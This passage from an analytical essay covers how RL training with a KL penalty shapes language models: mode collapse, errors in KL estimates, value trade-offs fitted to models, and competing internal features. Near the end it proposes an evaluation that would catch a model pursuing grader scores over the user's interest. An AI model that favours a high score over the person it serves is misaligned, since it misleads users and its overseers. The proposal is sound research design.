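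Multiple attempts at the same question provide a similar check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on checkable answers often become more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the success rate over many attempts sometimes falls below the base model's.

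To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average success on the first attempt rises from about 33% to 48%. With 50 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve the hard one with probability 0.92, while the trained model would solve it with probability 0.05.

The tilted optimum can't do worse than the base model over many attempts, because it multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is always greater than 1. It is therefore more likely to solve any problem that the base model can sometimes solve, whether in one attempt or in 50. So when a trained model does worse than its base over many attempts, it isn't at the optimum for those problems. They are often test problems that weren't used in training, so the model may have failed to generalize. The formula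 describes an optimum for every prompt, but training adjusts the network on only some of them.

Collapse is also milder outside such tasks. GX-Chen's team trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests with a reward model, then tested it on creative questions. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, and variety in wording rose.

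The team's remedy is to give good but unlikely replies a little extra reward. A reply y that scores above some threshold receives

r(z) + β ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

where z is the good reply that the base model finds most likely. If the base model gives 1 four times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, an answer of 2 earns an additional 0.014. That is enough to make the two numbers equally likely at the optimum, and many runs did learn to give them about equally often.

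This matters for the remainder test because an adjustment of about one percent of the reward removes the trace of the base model that the formula otherwise guarantees. Someone who saw only the resulting model would have no reason to think its base had preferred 1.

### Three ways to miss

Training can miss the optimum because it favors whatever the model already does often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that stores one adjustable number per outcome and always moves in the direction that raises average reward fastest. They prove that the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

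d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is outcome i's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, the more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster.

Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. The more common right answer is at first 60% of all right answers. Solving the equation gives it a share of 83% when the model is right 99% of the time, and 93% when the model is right 99.9% of the time. Sinha and colleagues describe the process as exponential. In this example it never stops, but it slows down because the advantage of a right answer shrinks as wrong answers disappear.

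The theorem is about average reward without a KL penalty. The penalty changes the result because it lowers the score of any reply that has become more common than the reward justifies. In the example, exact training with any positive β would eventually bring the share back to 60%. But the rate of correction is proportional to β and, roughly, to the probability of the neglected answer. When both are small, the correction can take far longer than anyone would train. Real training also uses only sampled replies, and an answer that has become very rare may never be sampled.

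Sinha's team tested whether a model reaches the optimum by training it on a grid with several equally rewarded peaks. The training included an entropy bonus, so the optimal policy would visit all the peaks equally often. The model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one peak. When the team divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the current batch, the model visited all the peaks.

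Training can also miss the optimum because the network can't represent it. A language model can easily memorize one valid reply word by word, but producing every valid reply in the base model's proportions is much harder, and Dymetman points to cases where it is provably impossible. Training is then limited to the distributions that the network can represent. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

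Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for a problem with three right answers and two wrong ones. The first is right 93% of the time and uses the right answers in the base model's proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer, which the base model gives 18% of the time. We can calculate from his figures that the second candidate scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.06.

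He then trains a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 if the first symbol matches the last. The base model gets this right 35% of the time. The model being trained can use only the middle symbol to choose the last one, so it can't learn the general rule.

| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
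| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

At β = 0.2, the model has learned the shortcut of repeating the first symbol. It almost never produces six of the nine valid sequences, although these make up about half of the base model's valid output.

The handicap doesn't explain the last stage, although Dymetman attributes the whole pattern to it. A handicapped model that repeats its first symbol is always right, and it can divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. That scores higher than always writing 000, because it is equally accurate and closer to the base. So the best handicapped model would still use all three sequences at β = 0.05, and training didn't reach it. The gain from reaching it is small. If the base model gave the three sequences equal probability, using all of them instead of one would raise the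 objective by 0.05 log 3, or about 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for being right.

Dymetman reports a similar failure even when the model could represent the optimum exactly. Training at a small β collapsed because the early gains in accuracy led the model to a single sequence before it had learned the rest. Training first at a moderate β and lowering it later largely prevented this. Two models with the same base, reward and final coefficient can therefore end up quite different, even though the formula gives them the same optimum.

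The last way is for the penalty to differ from the one the designers intended. GPT-2's reversed reward in 2019 was an accident, but some standard recipes contain errors of this kind. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with KL penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used two estimates of the KL divergence and put each either in the reward or directly in the loss.

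The worst combination was to put the estimate

ρ − 1 − log ρ, with ρ = π0(x)/π(x)

in the reward. The estimate is accurate on average, yet training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise in the training signal were responsible. For replies of a single step, their formula also implies a more specific reason, because training then maximizes

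E[r(x)] − β KL(π || π0) + β KL(π0 || π)

Close to the base model, the two divergences nearly cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. Further away, the last term grows without limit as the model's probability of some reply that the base model gives approaches zero. This objective therefore has no optimum, and it rewards the model for abandoning such replies.

At β = 0.05, using the plain log ratio in the reward, which works as intended, gave Qwen higher accuracy than GRPO's usual arrangement, with relative gains of 6% on problems like those in training and 19% on college science questions. Llama's relative gains were 16% and 4%. These results show that the choice of KL estimate makes a practical difference, but not that the models reached the tilted optimum.

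Training can miss the product of the two factors in many ways, so finding out what a network contains requires experiments on it.

### Honesty and kindness

One way to study a trained model's motivations is to borrow a psychological theory of people with conflicting aims. For example, when a friend asks what you think of her poem, you may want both to tell the truth and to spare her feelings. Yoon and colleagues built a mathematical model of such situations in 2020. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), it combines the value of being accurate, the value of making the listener feel good, and the speaker's desire to seem both kind and honest.

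The model has two layers. A simple speaker weighs accuracy against kindness, with a weight φ between 0 and 1 on accuracy. A more sophisticated speaker also considers what the listener will conclude about her from her choice of words. She balances accuracy, kindness and the impression she makes using a set of weights, ω. Researchers collect people's choices among a few remarks and find the weights that best predict those choices.

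*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies the same procedure to commercial language models and to open models at successive points during preference training. The open models differed in base model, feedback data and training method. The largest shifts in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model affected the outcome more than the choice of feedback data or method.

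We would expect the base model's influence from the formula. If two models with different bases are trained on the same reward with the same KL coefficient, their log odds at the optimum should differ by exactly as much as those of their bases, and longer training wouldn't remove the difference.

But it doesn't follow that the base model contributes a motive. Suppose that accuracy favors a critique of the poem over praise by 3 units and kindness favors praise over a critique by 3 units. A speaker who puts weight φ on accuracy and 1 − φ on kindness then favors the critique by 3(2φ − 1). The trained poem model at β = 1 favors the critique by 0.36, which gives φ = 0.56. If a base model with no preference between the two gets the same reward training, it favors the critique by 3, which gives φ = 1.

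On this measure, the second model puts weight only on accuracy, while the first puts almost as much weight on kindness as on accuracy. Yet both had the same reward training, and the first may differ only in a habit of praising poems, picked up from polite text. The psychological theory explains every choice by what the speaker values and has no term for habit, so fitting it to a model's choices counts any habit that affects them as a value.

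This simplification is reasonable for people because we have other evidence that they want to be kind, such as the fact that they send flowers. For language models, we would need a different source of evidence. The theory also covers only a choice among a few fixed remarks, whereas someone writing freely can be tactful in many other ways.

The early shifts may mean that the models quickly reached a balance and stayed there, in which case the base model's influence isn't just a sign of unfinished training. But developers often reduce the size of training steps over the course of training, which would also make the later changes smaller. Repeating the second half of training with larger steps would help distinguish these explanations. Neither result would show whether the balance is between motives or between habits.

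### Competing features in a running model

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studies the internal activity of a finished model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it writes. The researchers broke this activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to become active for a recognizable reason, such as a particular topic or the end of a sentence. They traced how features affected one another and the next word, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing some of the features.

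In one case, the model began to comply with a request and declined only after it had finished the sentence. Features that promoted continuing the sentence grammatically appeared to compete with features that promoted declining.

This comes closer to meeting the test of separate change than anything in the formula does. The features are active at run time in a single network, and researchers can alter some and leave others alone. It also looks like a conflict between how sentences go, which the base model learned, and something that later training encouraged.

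The token rule can produce the same pattern, even if the look-ahead term favors declining equally at every point. Suppose, as an invented example, that the term always multiplies the odds of declining by 400. In the middle of a sentence, the base model might break off to decline once in 100,000 times, so the trained model would do so about 0.4% of the time. At the start of a new sentence, the base model's odds of declining might be 1 to 100, so the trained model would decline about 80% of the time.

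Still, the two groups of features should not be equated with the two factors. The reward also favors grammatical sentences, since people dislike broken ones, so it may have helped shape the features for continuing a sentence. Conversely, the text that base models learn from includes people declining requests. The researchers also found evidence that fine-tuning had combined more specific features from earlier training into a general feature for harmful requests, which would then belong to neither factor alone.

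Features also compete in base models, before any reward training. When several words could come next, some of a model's activity favors one and some favors another, as when a base model gives substantial probability both to ending a sentence and to continuing it. To find out whether reward training introduced a conflict, researchers would need to look for the same features in the base model and see which connections had changed.

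The researchers worked largely with a simplified copy of the model, and they report that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A feature that favors finishing a sentence also looks more like a habit than a motive, since there is no sign that it would lead the model to find another way to finish.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

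A trained model could still have no motives, one motive, two motives, or a motive from the reward and a habit from the base model. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need situations in which each one predicts something different.

Editing internal states is one way to create such situations. If the poem model had one state for the reward term and another for the base term, doubling them should have these effects:

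| Change at β = 1 | Praise | Hint | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 |
| Reward term doubled | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Base term doubled | 0.690 | 0.239 | 0.071 |
| Both doubled | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.514 |

A result on one prompt wouldn't prove much, because a researcher who tries enough edits will find one that produces almost any three numbers. But if the same two edits produced the predicted changes on hundreds of unrelated prompts, it would be hard to argue that the network had only stored the finished probabilities. A single overall preference would also become less plausible, because the model would contain two quantities that vary independently. If no such edits existed, the model might still have two motives, but they wouldn't be the two factors.

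Even if researchers found two such states, either would count as a motive only if the behavior changed in ways that served an aim. If a model values kindness, the weight φ that researchers measure from its remarks about poems should predict what it does where polite wording is no help, such as when it must decide whether to tell a poet about a competition she would probably lose. With some users, being kind means being blunt, as when a poet says that flattery led her to waste a year's work. A model that wanted to be kind would have a reason to be blunt with her, while one with a habit of gentle phrasing would continue it.

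It is also unclear what a motive from the reward would make a model want. In training, the critique that helps the user is usually also the one that labelers like and the one that earns a high score, so a model could come to want any of these and behave the same way. Researchers can separate these motives by credibly telling the model that an automatic grader will score its reply and that this grader gives higher scores to praise. A model that wants a high score should then praise the poem, while one that wants to be useful to the poet should still criticize it. But a model might praise the poem only because it treats the remark about the grader as an instruction, so the test also needs a version in which the user says plainly that she doesn't care about the score.

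The most direct way to test what a model keeps of its base is to change what the base learned before reward training. Researchers could train two base models on texts that lead to equally frequent praise for different reasons. In one set of texts, critics praise poems to encourage beginners, while in the other, praise is just the customary way to open a review. Both models would then get the same reward training in favor of critiques, and their ordinary replies might be indistinguishable. If the first model still encouraged beginners in other ways, such as suggesting a class or a friendlier magazine, and the second didn't, the first would have kept a motive from its base and the second a habit, even though the formula gives both the same base factor.
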